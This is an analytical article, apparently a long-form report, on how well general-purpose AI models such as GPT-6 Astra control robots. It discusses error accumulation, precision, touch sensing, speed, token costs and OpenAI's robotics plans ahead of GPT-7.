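Wang offered an explanation for such failures at the World Robot Conference in August 2026. According to 高, he compared robots with language models, which take in and put out digital code with almost no loss. A robot adds a small error each time it looks at the scene and moves. Its camera may show it about to grasp an object, but an error in position or touch over the last few millimetres or centimetres makes the grasp fail. Wang said this is why success drops so sharply outside the scene where a model was trained.

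In an invented example, a robot has to put a wooden piece into a slot. It misjudges the slot's position by 3 mm, the arm stops 2 mm from its target, and the piece shifts 2 mm in the gripper. If all three errors point the same way, the piece ends up 7 mm off. If they are independent, a typical total is about 4 mm (√(3² + 2² + 2²)). Either total would be fine for a wide bowl, but if the slot leaves only 1 mm of room, the piece lands on the rim. Training can compensate for these errors in a fixed scene, where they are much the same every time, but a different object or camera position changes them.

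Wang's account needs qualifying because Astra takes new images after each movement and can correct much of the earlier error, so errors don't simply keep growing. The remaining errors are those the images don't show, and they matter most at the end of a task, when the gripper and the object often hide the opening.

### Long tasks and retries

Small failure rates also build up over the steps of a task. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the robot can't repair any failure, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. A ten-step task succeeds about 82 percent of the time if each step succeeds 98 percent of the time, and about 60 percent of the time if each step succeeds 95 percent of the time. To complete a 20-step task 80 percent of the time, the robot has to succeed at each step about 98.9 percent of the time.

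Some companies say their trained models are already that reliable on certain tasks. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) describes one such model, from Generalist. A robot that did each step of an unfamiliar 20-step chore with 99 percent reliability would finish the chore 82 percent of the time, barely above Wang's threshold.

Retries greatly improve these figures. If the robot can try each step twice and a failed try changes nothing, a 95 percent chance of success per try becomes 99.75 percent per step (1 − 0.05²). The robot then completes ten steps about 98 percent of the time instead of 60 percent.

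But the robot cannot undo some failures. If each try succeeds with probability p and fails irreversibly with probability r, the step succeeds with probability p / (p + r), even with unlimited retries. Harmless failures don't appear in the formula because the robot tries again after them. The table uses p = 0.95.

| Share of failures the robot cannot undo | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
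| none | 100% | 100% |
| one in five | 90% | 81% |
| half | 77% | 59% |
| all | 60% | 36% |

A robot that makes few permanent mistakes can therefore succeed even if it is quite clumsy. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes several permanent mistakes in simulation. In one trial, a cup tipped over early and the liquid spilled onto the table. Astra stood the cup up and went on pouring, but it could not put the spilled liquid back, and the trial failed with most of its movement steps unused. In another, a peg slipped from the robot's hand to the floor. Astra judged that the peg was out of reach and parked the arms.

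Real robots can fail permanently in more ways. When a gripper touched the table while folding thin cloth, the safety system stopped the arm, which usually ended the trial. Two of the three attempts to insert a plug with the PiPER arm ended in a collision fault, and Astra could not restart the hardware.

The formula also overestimates the chance of success, because it treats every retry as independent. A robot that has misunderstood the problem will probably fail in the same way again. The joint research team found that successful recoveries usually involved a real change of strategy. For example, Astra failed to fold a pair of glasses until it approached them from the side and lifted them slightly to test its grip.

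### A bowl and a slot

The clearest evidence about the last few millimetres comes from Robocurve, a group that tests AI models on real robots. Huxiu dates the group's first results to September 4, the day after OpenAI released Astra. According to Huxiu, Astra received images from three cameras and directly controlled the grippers of two arms. It put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 trials, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

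Both tasks require the robot to find an object, pick it up, carry it and put it down, and they differ mainly in how accurately it has to do so. In many of the failed trials, Astra found the piece, gripped its knob and brought it close to the slot. If it got that far as reliably as it handled the block, it completed the insertion in only about one in nine of the trials in which it reached the slot. The knob is probably harder to grip than a block, so the true figure may be a little higher.

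Models trained on robot data have similar trouble. Huxiu reports that a general robot model from Physical Intelligence could easily pick up a screwdriver, but needed further training by trial and error before it could quickly line the screwdriver up with an M3 screw, whose thread is 3 mm across. It also had difficulty with network cables, power cables and cable ties at the same stage. A lack of robot data in Astra's training is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

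Zhou and colleagues looked for the same pattern across 164 simulated tasks, sorted by what each demands. Astra succeeded in 73 percent of trials on tasks that test understanding and in 36 percent on tasks that need precision. These averages exaggerate the gap, because almost half of the precision trials and none of the understanding trials came from RoboCasa GR1, a benchmark for a humanoid with fingered hands, where Astra succeeded in only 19 percent of trials overall. Comparing tasks within a single benchmark is fairer. On RoboDojo the rates were 31 percent for understanding and 16 percent for precision, and on RoboTwin 2.0, another benchmark for two-armed robots, they were 92 and 78 percent. Astra succeeded less often on precision tasks in both, but it can already do a good deal of precise work.

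### Turning an object while moving it

Zhou and colleagues also built a benchmark, LIBERO-GeoMotion, around the movements that were hardest for Astra. It has nine kinds of task with four scenes each. The goals are easy to understand, such as standing a book in a narrow slot or carrying a long bar through an opening. The instructions give only the result, so the model has to work out the path.

Without a demonstration, Astra succeeded in 4 of the 36 scenes, or 11.1 percent. It placed a bottle in a rack twice and moved a mango twice, but failed all the scenes of the other seven kinds. With demonstrations, it succeeded in half. It stored two mugs with their handles pointing the right way in all four scenes that required this, after failing all four without a demonstration. It did not get a package into a drawer in either condition.

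Many of these failures began well before the last few millimetres. Astra gripped the long bar correctly but did not turn it in time, and the bar jammed at the opening. In another trial, the mango it was carrying hit a vase and knocked it over. Astra seems to plan mostly for where the gripper has to go, whereas a person carrying a ladder through a house plans for both ends.

This result is a bigger problem for Wang's prediction than the one with the puzzle piece. Few household tasks require a fit within a millimetre, but people constantly turn things as they carry them, such as when they shelve a book or load a dishwasher. But Zhou and colleagues chose the tasks to expose a weakness, so 11 percent isn't an estimate of how Astra would do on ordinary chores.

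The trials on a real two-armed robot made by ROKAE covered a wider range. Each task had five trials without a demonstration and five with one demonstration of a similar task.

| Task | Without a demonstration | With one demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| put a block in a bowl | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| pick up a mango beside a peach | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| fit a block into a close-fitting cup | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
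| pour objects from a cup into a drawer | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| swap fruit and vegetables on a shelf | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| all tasks | 10 of 25 | 20 of 25 |

The mango was longer than the gripper could open, so the robot had to turn its wrist and grip the fruit across its shorter side. The peach also blocked the way down. In one of the failures with the cup, Astra gripped the block well but then turned the wrist as far as the joint allowed, which made the insertion impossible.

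One demonstration doubled the number of successes, and in one trial Astra poured two objects into the drawer at once, which nobody had shown it. The robot could therefore make the movements, and the main difficulty was choosing them. A better model could fix this without better motors or hands, which supports Wang's view that AI is the main obstacle.

### Hands with fingers

Most of the robots in these tests had grippers with two parallel jaws. Hands with fingers can do more, but the model has to control many more joints and keep track of many points of contact. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, Galbot tested such hands on ten simulated tasks with five trials each. The scores run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit, so they are higher than success rates would be.

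Astra averaged 16.6 under direct control. The learned model π0.5, which Galbot had trained on 100 demonstrations of each task, averaged 44.2 on its own. Assisted control, which used both models, averaged 61.6. On the mug-hanging task, the three scores were 4, 62 and 82.

Under direct control, Astra often failed to grasp the object. Sometimes it closed all the fingers at once and pushed the object away. It was much better at noticing when π0.5 had missed a grasp or dropped something. Its corrections made up 12 percent of the movement steps under assisted control, but they probably account for most of the 17-point gain over π0.5.

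Galbot then tested whether Astra could keep turning a block already in the hand to follow a rotating target. Astra kept the block within about 6 degrees of the target 4.4 percent of the time, compared with 63.5 percent for a controller trained for this task by trial and error. Neither dropped the block in five trials. Turning an object in the hand requires some fingers to let go and move to a new position while the others hold on, but Astra hardly changed its grip.

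Demonstrations and extra steps probably help with fingers too. In the joint research team's tests, Astra succeeded 87.3 percent of the time on DexJoCo, a different set of tasks for fingered hands. It had been given recordings that included finger positions, and was allowed up to ten times the usual number of steps. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks are not equally difficult, but Galbot's score of 16.6 shouldn't be taken as the most Astra can do with a hand.

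### Mistaken success and lost progress

A robot can retry a failed step only if it detects the failure. The joint research team describes a trial in which Astra had to hang mugs on pegs. In the head camera's image, a mug's handle overlapped a peg, and Astra treated the mug as hung. It had not checked that the peg went through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table. Galbot reports a similar error in a task where an egg had to stand upright. Astra treated the task as finished while the egg lay on its side.

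In simulation, the mistake often becomes apparent because the trial continues, but that may not be enough to correct it. In a jigsaw task, Astra reported that four pieces formed the required rectangle, although it noted that the trial had not ended. It kept adjusting the pieces and pulled them apart. The continuing trial indicated that something was wrong, but not which gap still had to be closed. In a kitchen, without that signal, Astra would probably have stopped with the puzzle unfinished or the egg on its side.

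Astra also sometimes undoes its own work. After putting away a laptop and hanging a pair of headphones on a stand, it went back to straighten one earcup and pulled the headphones off the stand. It ran out of steps before it could hang them up again. In one of Zhou and colleagues' trials, the robot's hand pushed an open drawer towards its closed position while placing a cup.

These mistakes lower the chance of completing a long task below pⁿ, because that formula assumes that a finished step stays finished. If every later movement has a small chance of disturbing an earlier result, more finished work is at risk as the task goes on, and the robot has to keep checking it. A final check before leaving the room would catch many of these errors, and engineers could add one to the harness without waiting for a new model.

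### Touch and a better view

Engineers can also give the model more information about contact. Some touch sensors have a soft gel pad on the fingertip with a small camera behind it. When the finger presses on something, the gel deforms, and the camera records the deformation as an ordinary colour image. A model that already accepts images can take this one as input without being modified.

*GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation, in a project called TacTalent. Astra received one to three demonstrations per task. Its average success rate on the eight tasks of the UniVTAC benchmark was 76.3 percent with cameras alone and 93.8 percent with touch images added. The largest gain was in pulling a key out of a lock, from 3 successes in 10 trials to 9. In one trial, Astra recognized from the images that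 the key was twisted, eased the twist and pulled again.

Other tests of touch had very different results.

| Study | What the robot did | Cameras only | With touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | eight UniVTAC tasks | 76.3% | 93.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | eleven OpenViTac tasks | 80.6% | 81.8% |
| *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision--Tactile--Language--Action Models* | inserting a tube into a hole | 31% | 99% |
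| Zhou and colleagues | five UniVTAC tasks, touch as images | 14% | 30% |
| Zhou and colleagues | five UniVTAC tasks, touch as written forces | 14% | 50% |

Touch probably helped so little on OpenViTac because that benchmark always provides a wrist camera, whereas six of the eight UniVTAC tasks have only a fixed one. Yang and colleagues suggest that touch adds less when the model can already see the details. In several tasks meant to require touch, Astra could tell the objects apart by their visible texture. Without touch, it also inserted a USB plug in all ten trials, while the best earlier model on that benchmark had succeeded 27 percent of the time.

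In the tube task, touch changed what the robot did after a failed attempt. Without touch, Astra kept pressing down and pulling back at nearly the same angle, but with it, Astra tried other angles until the tube went in.

Zhou and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about touch images. Astra did much better when it received the forces as written numbers, and adding the images to the numbers made no further difference (48 percent). Images may be convenient to feed into the model, but they may not be the form it can use best. The low success rates in this comparison probably reflect a lack of demonstrations, since Astra succeeded in 72.5 percent of UniVTAC trials in a separate run with demonstrations, touch and exact distance measurements.

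Touch can also mislead the model. Four of Yang and colleagues' 19 tasks went slightly worse with it, though most tasks had only ten trials, so some of these drops amount to one or two trials. In three pairs of trials the team examined, Astra had to tell a heavy block from a light one. With cameras alone, it loosened the grip, detected the block slipping and identified the weight correctly. With touch, it interpreted a faint change in the gel image as a sign of low weight and chose wrongly. In another failed trial, Astra detected that an HDMI plug was blocked but couldn't determine which way to tilt it. The plug was still outside the socket after 120 decisions and 600 movements.

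A better view can sometimes substitute for touch, as when Astra aimed a free arm's camera at the mouth of a vase before putting a flower in. 虎嗅 describes a harder version, in which Xu Huazhe's team at Tsinghua University split the lower end of the stem so that it spread apart, and Astra pinched the two halves together before inserting them. Neither account gives a success rate. In both cases, the robot made a difficult insertion easier by changing its view or the object, which may be more practical for a household robot than placing the stem to within a millimetre.

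The main weakness of the touch results is that they all come from simulation, where gel pads don't wear out or get dirty and plugs don't bend. The joint team's real robots failed at plug insertion in all 11 attempts, but they had neither demonstrations nor touch images. Nobody in these studies repeated the plug test on a real robot with Astra given both, so it is hard to say how many of the failures they would prevent.

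### Rodney Brooks's objection

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, argued a year before Astra that dexterity would not come from the kind of training most humanoid companies use. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he points out that machine learning has had great success with speech, images and text, which people already had ways to record and reproduce. Engineers also prepared the data in ways that reflect how people hear, see and write. No comparable technology exists for touch, so people cannot record what a hand feels and play it back to someone else.

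Brooks then argues that skilled hands depend on touch. In an experiment by Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Companies such as Figure and Tesla train their humanoids on videos of people working, which contain no information about touch. Brooks concludes that these companies are collecting the wrong data, and that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

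Astra's results contradict part of this. It performed well in simulated insertion tasks after at most a few demonstrations with touch images, without the large collection of touch data that Brooks thinks training needs. With cameras alone, it also beat the best earlier models, including ones trained to use touch, on both of Yang and colleagues' benchmarks. Vision can evidently replace more of touch than Brooks allowed. A roboticist told Scientific American about a robot that spreads peanut butter and estimates how hard it is pressing by watching the knife bend and squash the bread. This worked far better than the roboticist had expected.

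The match experiment also supports Brooks less strongly than it first appears to. The woman lit the match with numb fingertips in about 28 seconds. She had big advantages over a robot with only a camera, because she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm and had a lifetime of practice. But a robot as clumsy and slow as she was would pass Wang's test, which has no time limit.

Brooks's argument about fingers is better supported. Turning a block in the hand requires continuously adjusting the grip, as he describes, and Astra could barely do it. The errors with the heavy block also support him, because Astra misread the sideways pull that people use to judge an object's weight. Brooks further argues that robots have to learn how touch should modify a plan, rather than a direct link from each sensation to a movement. Astra did something close to this with the stuck key.

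Wang's date could hold even if Brooks is right about dexterity. A robot can pass the 80/80 test in a home while failing a fifth of the tasks, so it would not need human-like fingertips if jobs like lighting matches made up less than a fifth of the list. It would still have to carry a book to a shelf without tipping it over and notice when a mug was not on its hook.

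## Speed, cost and where the computing is done

Wang's 80/80 test has no time limit, so a very slow robot could pass it, but few businesses would buy one. Speed and cost therefore matter mainly for his second prediction, large-scale use, which he said still needs better efficiency.

### One decision, from image to movement

A robot under Astra's direct control spends most of its time standing still while the model reasons and writes the next command. Artificial Analysis has timed both stages on written questions. Astra takes 3.29 seconds to begin its answer at the lowest reasoning effort and 238.49 seconds, or almost four minutes, at the highest. It then writes about 37 tokens a second.

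The table combines these measurements with three assumptions: two megabytes of images on a 50-megabit connection, a command of 80 tokens, and a movement that lasts one second.

| Stage | Lowest effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| sending the images | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| reasoning | 3.3 s | 238.5 s |
| writing the command | 2.2 s | 2.2 s |
| moving | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| total | 6.8 s | 242.0 s |

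The robot moves for about 15 percent of the time at the lowest reasoning effort and 0.4 percent at the highest, so faster motors would save little time. Robot images may take more or less time to process than written questions, but the reasoning would have to become very short before another stage took longer.

People reach through empty air without deliberating and slow down only near the object. Astra may reason as long about the easy part of a movement as about the hard part, because whoever runs the robot usually sets the effort level beforehand. The model can stop reasoning early, but it must first process the new images and the history of the attempt to determine that a move is easy.

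A robot's speed depends on how many decisions its model makes as well as how long each one takes. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest between general-purpose models. With the full control software, tasks that tested how well a model follows instructions took an average of 16.7 decisions and 32.5 minutes, or nearly two minutes per decision. When the testers removed the feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, the model needed 35.6 decisions and 58 minutes, and its success rate fell from 90 to 80 percent. A robot can easily get this feedback from its own joints, and in this test it saved about 26 minutes per task.

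### Simulations that stop the clock

In Galbot's walking test, reported in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, 30 seconds of simulated movement required 250 calls to Astra. The calls averaged 39.86 seconds each and took 2 hours and 46 minutes in total, 332 times as long as the walk itself. The simulator paused its physics during every call, but a real humanoid would have run out of movements to follow within a second.

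Walking is an extreme case, because Astra had to describe the motion of the whole body. Tabletop tasks need fewer decisions and shorter commands. But pausing the clock hides the effect of the delay in any task where something moves by itself. During a 40-second call, a conveyor belt running at 10 centimetres a second carries a part four metres, and a kettle pouring 20 millilitres a second empties 800 millilitres into a cup before the model can tell the robot to stop.

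*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that when the joint research team didn't pause its simulated apartment while Astra chose an action, some of Astra's observations were out of date by the time the robot acted on them. High success rates from paused simulations are therefore most relevant to objects that stay still, such as laundry on a chair.

### What a task costs

OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It adds a 25 percent surcharge for storing input and gives a 90 percent discount when a later call reuses that stored (cached) input.

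The discount matters a lot for robots, because the harness usually sends the whole history of the attempt with every call. If each decision adds k tokens of images and text, n decisions require

k × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens of input in total. Doubling the number of decisions therefore roughly quadruples the input. The next table assumes 3,000 new tokens per decision and leaves out the cost of the model's output.

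| Decisions | Total input | Cost of new input | Cost of cached input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.8 million tokens | $1.88 | $3.68 | $5.55 |
| 100 | 15.2 million tokens | $3.75 | $14.85 | $18.60 |
| 200 | 60.3 million tokens | $7.50 | $59.70 | $67.20 |

In the row with 100 decisions, 98 percent of the input is cached. The joint research team found about the same share in its own runs and estimated its costs at $1 per million tokens, which is slightly too low at Astra's list prices. A million tokens cost $1.18 if the remaining 2 percent is all new input, and $1.98 if it is all output.

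Published costs vary widely. *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) reports that in Robocurve's tests on real robot arms, Astra cost $0.94 per run and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cost $2.12. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), from the data company Toloka, reports a cost of about $5 per attempt when Astra controlled a real two-armed robot. The robot had to pick up the named object from a set of three and put it in the correct container out of two. It succeeded in 90 percent of 20 scenes.

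*单任务要花36美元成本，OpenAI这机器人路线能走通吗？*, a self-published column by 数码选购课 (2026), reports that Nvidia's Astranomy project compared two ways of using Astra on RoboLab's 120 simulated tasks. As an agent, Astra succeeded in 74.8 percent of trials and used 30.9 million tokens per success, at a cost of $36.40. With "stateless" calls, which do not carry over the history, it succeeded in 66.3 percent of trials, at $1.96 per task.

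*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control models, gives the highest figure. In November 2026 the best language model completed one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC's real robots. Counting failed attempts, each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 in tokens, or about three minutes and $11.50 per attempt.

Dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate makes the figures easier to compare. The table applies the joint team's one-dollar rule to Galbot's trials.

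| Test | Robot | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robocurve, block into a bowl | real | 95% | $1 |
| Nvidia, stateless calls | simulated | 66% | $3 |
| Toropov, choosing among objects | real | 90% | $6 |
| Galbot, assisted control | simulated | 48% | $26 |
| Nvidia, agent | simulated | 75% | $36 |
| Galbot, direct control | simulated | 26% | $87 |
| Playground, hardest tasks | real | about 10% | $115 |

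The tasks in the table differ too much to rank the methods, but the table does show how much failures add to the cost of each success. If a run of Robocurve's puzzle-piece task cost the same as a run of its block task, each successful insertion cost $9.40, because Astra succeeded in only two of 20 runs.

Playground's figures also imply that tokens cost $230 for every hour the robot works. The newsletter Latent Space estimated that Astra costs only about $6 an hour, but it counted only output tokens, at 33 a second. That leaves out most of a robot's token cost, which comes from rereading its own history rather than from writing short commands.

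### A part every 40 seconds

Some of Wang's pilots are in factories, where speed matters most. Suppose a station has to finish one part every 40 seconds. At the average delay in Galbot's walking test, the model could make only one decision per part. If a part needed 16.7 decisions, the average in the simulated contest, each could take at most 2.4 seconds, including the movement. Even at its lowest effort setting, Astra takes longer than that to begin an answer. A task that takes 32.5 minutes would take about 49 times as long as the station allows.

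The factory could run 49 robots to keep up, but the tokens for each part would cost the same. The station makes 90 parts an hour, so if a worker costs the employer $30 an hour, labour comes to 33 cents per part. Robocurve's block costs three times that, Toropov's task about 17 times, and a success by Nvidia's agent 109 times.

Robots with models trained for one job are much closer to human speed. Gao Jiyang's estimate of 70 to 80 percent of human efficiency would mean 50 to 57 seconds for a part that takes a person 40. Speed is therefore mostly a problem for general-purpose models, the kind on which Wang bases his optimism.

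Speed matters less in a home. Few people would mind if a robot took half an hour to clear the table while they were out, but most would object to paying $5 each time. For household use, the cost of each decision may be a bigger obstacle than the time it takes, which is another reason to expect businesses to buy these robots first.

### Fewer and shorter decisions

Engineers can have the model issue several movements per decision. Issuing four at a time needs about a quarter as many calls, but in the joint team's tests the model succeeded about a quarter less often. If an attempt used the same number of movements either way, and each call cost the same, a success would still cost about a third as much as with one movement per call. A factory might accept the extra failures if they don't damage the parts. Letting Astra choose between one and four movements is the better choice, because it raised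 the success rate and also saved calls.

Another remedy is to have Astra review the proposals of a faster model, as in assisted control. π0.5 supplied most of the movement in Galbot's RoboDojo trials, but token use fell by only 45 percent, from 1.132 billion under direct control to 624.8 million. Astra still had to read every proposal, including those it accepted unchanged. An average assisted trial had 855 steps, or about 34 seconds of movement. Astra approved at most 15 steps at a time, so it had to make at least 57 decisions. These would take more than three minutes even if Astra needed only 3.29 seconds to begin each one.

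Assisted control also succeeded more often, so its cost per success fell by 70 percent. The saving would be larger if the robot called Astra only when something went wrong. But then the faster model or a simple monitor would have to detect the failure, which is one of the main things Astra contributes.

Nvidia's stateless calls save the most money for the smallest drop in success rate. Each success costs about a twelfth as much as with the agent, and the success rate is 8.5 points lower. The drop could be much larger on tasks where the robot has to remember what it has tried. In a small test reported by 华尔街见闻, a model with its full history put a block into a box in all four layouts. Without the history, it succeeded in two, and in the other two it picked up the block and then repeated the same failed placement. A short written summary of past attempts might keep most of the benefit of the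 full history for much less money.

### Saving a solved task as code

If a robot does the same job all day, a general-purpose model can write a program for that job once, and the program can then run without the model. Toropov tried this on the two-armed robot before testing direct control. Astra wrote software that finds the objects with a separate image model, builds a three-dimensional scene and plans the arm's path. One engineer did in a couple of evenings what used to take several engineers months.

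The program succeeded in 60 percent of scenes with one object and one container and in 30 percent of the harder scenes, compared with 90 percent for direct control in the harder scenes. It was good at finding the right object but almost always failed on unusual shapes such as clamps, because it had no rule for gripping them. In a third arrangement, Astra chose from a list of ready-made movements by their written descriptions and succeeded in only 25 percent of the easier scenes. Apparently Astra's advantage comes from looking at each new scene and adjusting the movement to it, and a fixed program loses most of that advantage.

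This trade-off is better in a factory, where the parts and their positions hardly change. *通用大模型正在重做机器人的研发与交付* (陈, 2026) describes a customer project at the automation start-up MicroFactory in which general-purpose models designed the control scheme and a dedicated program ran the job. The account comes from the company's founder and covers a single customer. Still, this approach may be how general-purpose models first become useful in factories, since their delay and token price don't affect the running machine, though it would not help a robot in a home it has never seen.

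### Smaller and faster models

The simplest way to speed up a decision is to lower the model's reasoning effort. On Artificial Analysis's written tasks, this cuts the average time per task from 23.3 to 3.9 minutes and the average cost from $6.24 to $1.42. The wait for the first token falls by a factor of 72, but the whole task is only six times faster because reading and writing still take time. These tests don't measure how much a robot's success rate would fall at lower effort.

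Another option is a cheaper model such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which offered the best value in the simulated contest, according to 华尔街见闻. But its score dropped more than twice as far as Astra's when the testers added noise to the images or blocked part of the lens. Both problems occur constantly on real robots.

Engineers can also distil a large model by training a small one to imitate it. This looks cheap for a single job. Galbot trained π0.5 on 100 demonstrations per task, and if Nvidia's agent supplied 100 successful runs at $36.40 each, the data would cost $3,640. The factory station would spend that much on its first hundred parts if it used the agent directly. Once trained, the small model would run at its own speed, with no bill for Astra. But it would probably be good only at tasks like those it was trained on, the weakness that made people turn to general-purpose models.

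New models also tend to finish tasks faster. OpenAI reports that Astra takes about 40 minutes on average to complete tasks on an ordinary computer, compared with 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new model sped robots up by the same factor, closing a 49-fold gap would take about six new models.

Playground projects a faster fall in cost. If progress since September continues for a year, the best model would finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks, at about three minutes and $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter, at roughly 12 minutes and $46 each. Both projections assume that the model fails less often but that each attempt stays as slow and expensive as it is now, so they may underestimate future speed. The faster projection may also overestimate success, because it extends a three-month trend over a whole year. Even in that projection,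 the robot would be more than four times too slow for the factory station.

### Computing in the cloud or on the robot

Astra runs in data centres, so a robot that uses it has to send its images over the internet and wait for the reply. The internet connection currently causes little of the delay. In the earlier breakdown, sending the images took 0.3 of the 6.8 seconds, and the signal's round trip might add another 0.1. Running the same model on the robot would save at most about 6 percent of the time. The robot's own computer would probably be slower by more than that, because it has to run on a battery.

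The argument for computing on the robot gets stronger as models get faster. If a future model needed only 0.2 seconds per decision, a network delay of 0.4 seconds would triple the wait. A robot walking at half a metre per second would cover 20 centimetres during that delay.

Some of the computing has to be done on the robot. A controller that updates a humanoid's balance 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds per update, which is less than many internet connections need for a round trip. The robot also has to stay safe if the connection drops while it is carrying a pot of hot soup, for example. Owners may also object to cloud computing because the robot would send pictures of their homes to an outside company all day.

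Using the robot's own computer is also cheaper when the work is constant. At Playground's rate of $230 an hour, tokens would cost as much as a $3,000 computer after 13 hours. But such a computer would run a much smaller model, so a company would save money only if the smaller model could do the job.

数码选购课 expects small models on the robot to handle routine movements and the general-purpose model to handle planning and exceptions. The cost of the general-purpose model then depends on how often the robot calls it. A call that sends 3,000 new tokens and produces 600 tokens of reasoning and commands costs about six cents. At one call a minute, that is $3.60 an hour, which many businesses could afford.

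One call a minute is plausible in a warehouse where the robot has handled the same boxes for months, but less so in an unfamiliar home, where almost every cupboard could be an exception. The robot would therefore still have to rely heavily on the slow, expensive model in the setting that the 80/80 test describes.

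## Whether GPT-7 can be expected to close the gap

Wang expects a better model to remove most of the remaining failures, delays and costs. His October remarks amount to the following argument, though he never set it out step by step. General-purpose models improve a great deal every month or two. GPT-6 brought a jump in robot control, although OpenAI had not built it for robots. The next major model may therefore bring another, perhaps one large enough to close the gap.

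The premises do not establish the conclusion, because a second jump as large as the first could still leave robots well short of the 80/80 test. The premises can be checked, though, against evidence that OpenAI and several testers have published since Wang spoke.

### How often the models improve

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 75 days later. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) lists GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra in between, and OpenAI's news page dates Terra to October 26. OpenAI therefore released new models three times in those 75 days, or once every 25 days on average, which is more often than Wang said.

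Most of these releases were not big advances in ability. Keverenge writes that since September OpenAI has focused on offering flagship-level intelligence at a fraction of the cost, and gives both 6.1 models as examples. GPT-6.2 Astra also owes much of its appeal to its price. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that it scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

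Some early testers complained that GPT-6.2 got stuck in unproductive loops or ended tasks too soon. OpenAI thinks some of these testers missed last-minute improvements. If the complaints are right, ending tasks too soon would be a serious fault in a robot, since GPT-6 Astra already sometimes stopped with a mug off its hook or an egg on its side.

For robots, the more important question is how often the best available model gets much better at controlling them. Playground rates robot-control models on an index where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. It compares each leader with π0, the best model on the index in October 2024. From September until early November, the leader's odds of outscoring π0 stayed near 20 to 1, although the leader changed several times. Then, within eight days, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the odds to 50 to 1 and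 GPT-6.2 Astra raised them to 104 to 1.

Wang's "every month or two" is thus about right for new models but a little fast for large improvements in robot control. OpenAI's two Astra models so far came two and a half months apart. At that rate, about five more improvements would fit into the year after November 2026, but one interval is not enough to establish a reliable rate.

### What OpenAI has said about GPT-7 and robots

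The 2027 date for GPT-7 is Wang's own expectation, and he cited no OpenAI announcement for it. In 胡's report, he states it conditionally, saying "if GPT-7 comes out next year". If OpenAI released GPT-7 in 2028, or gave the name to a cheaper model with little new ability, the main reason he gave in Shanghai would no longer support his timeline for robots.

OpenAI doesn't market its current models mainly as robot controllers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has sections on professional documents, computer use, web design, code, cybersecurity and safety, and none on robots. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly praised GPT-6.2 Astra's robot results a few days later, so the company was paying attention to them.

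OpenAI's reorganization of its robotics work is better evidence of its plans. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reported on November 13 that the company had moved its robotics researchers into its main research team, under chief research officer Mark Chen, and its applied robotics and hardware staff into the larger organization that Brockman runs. The change was so recent that OpenAI still had a booth reserved at CoRL, a robotics conference in Austin that week, though the booth was empty when Fortune's reporter visited.

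A spokesperson told Fortune that the reorganization was meant to speed up robotics. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's researchers had assumed the best approach was to build on models such as Sora, its video generator, which needed some implicit understanding of the physical world to produce realistic scenes. OpenAI changed course after GPT-6 Astra and other general-purpose models turned out to work on robots directly. Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University interpreted the move as a sign that OpenAI regards robotics as "no longer a special problem".

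This is good evidence that OpenAI takes Wang's route seriously, but saving money may also have played a part. Shao notes that the company was under pressure to cut its losses and had already dropped Sora and other projects. But 虎嗅 reports that OpenAI leased 200,000 square feet in the San Francisco Bay Area for robotics in March and advertised many more robotics jobs in September, which a company would be unlikely to do if it were cutting back.

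OpenAI is also developing its own humanoid. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, is aiming for a first public demonstration in 2027, the year Wang expects GPT-7. But a first demonstration is far from a finished product, and OpenAI has changed its robotics plans before. It closed a robotics team in 2020, started a new one in 2024, and worked with the robot company Figure until February 2025.

### Whether anyone trained the models for robots

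Wang's argument is strongest if robot control is a by-product of general intelligence, because GPT-7 would then improve at it even if nobody at OpenAI thought about robots. OpenAI's account of its plans supports the by-product view for GPT-6 Astra, since the company was betting on video models at the time and seems not to have expected the result.

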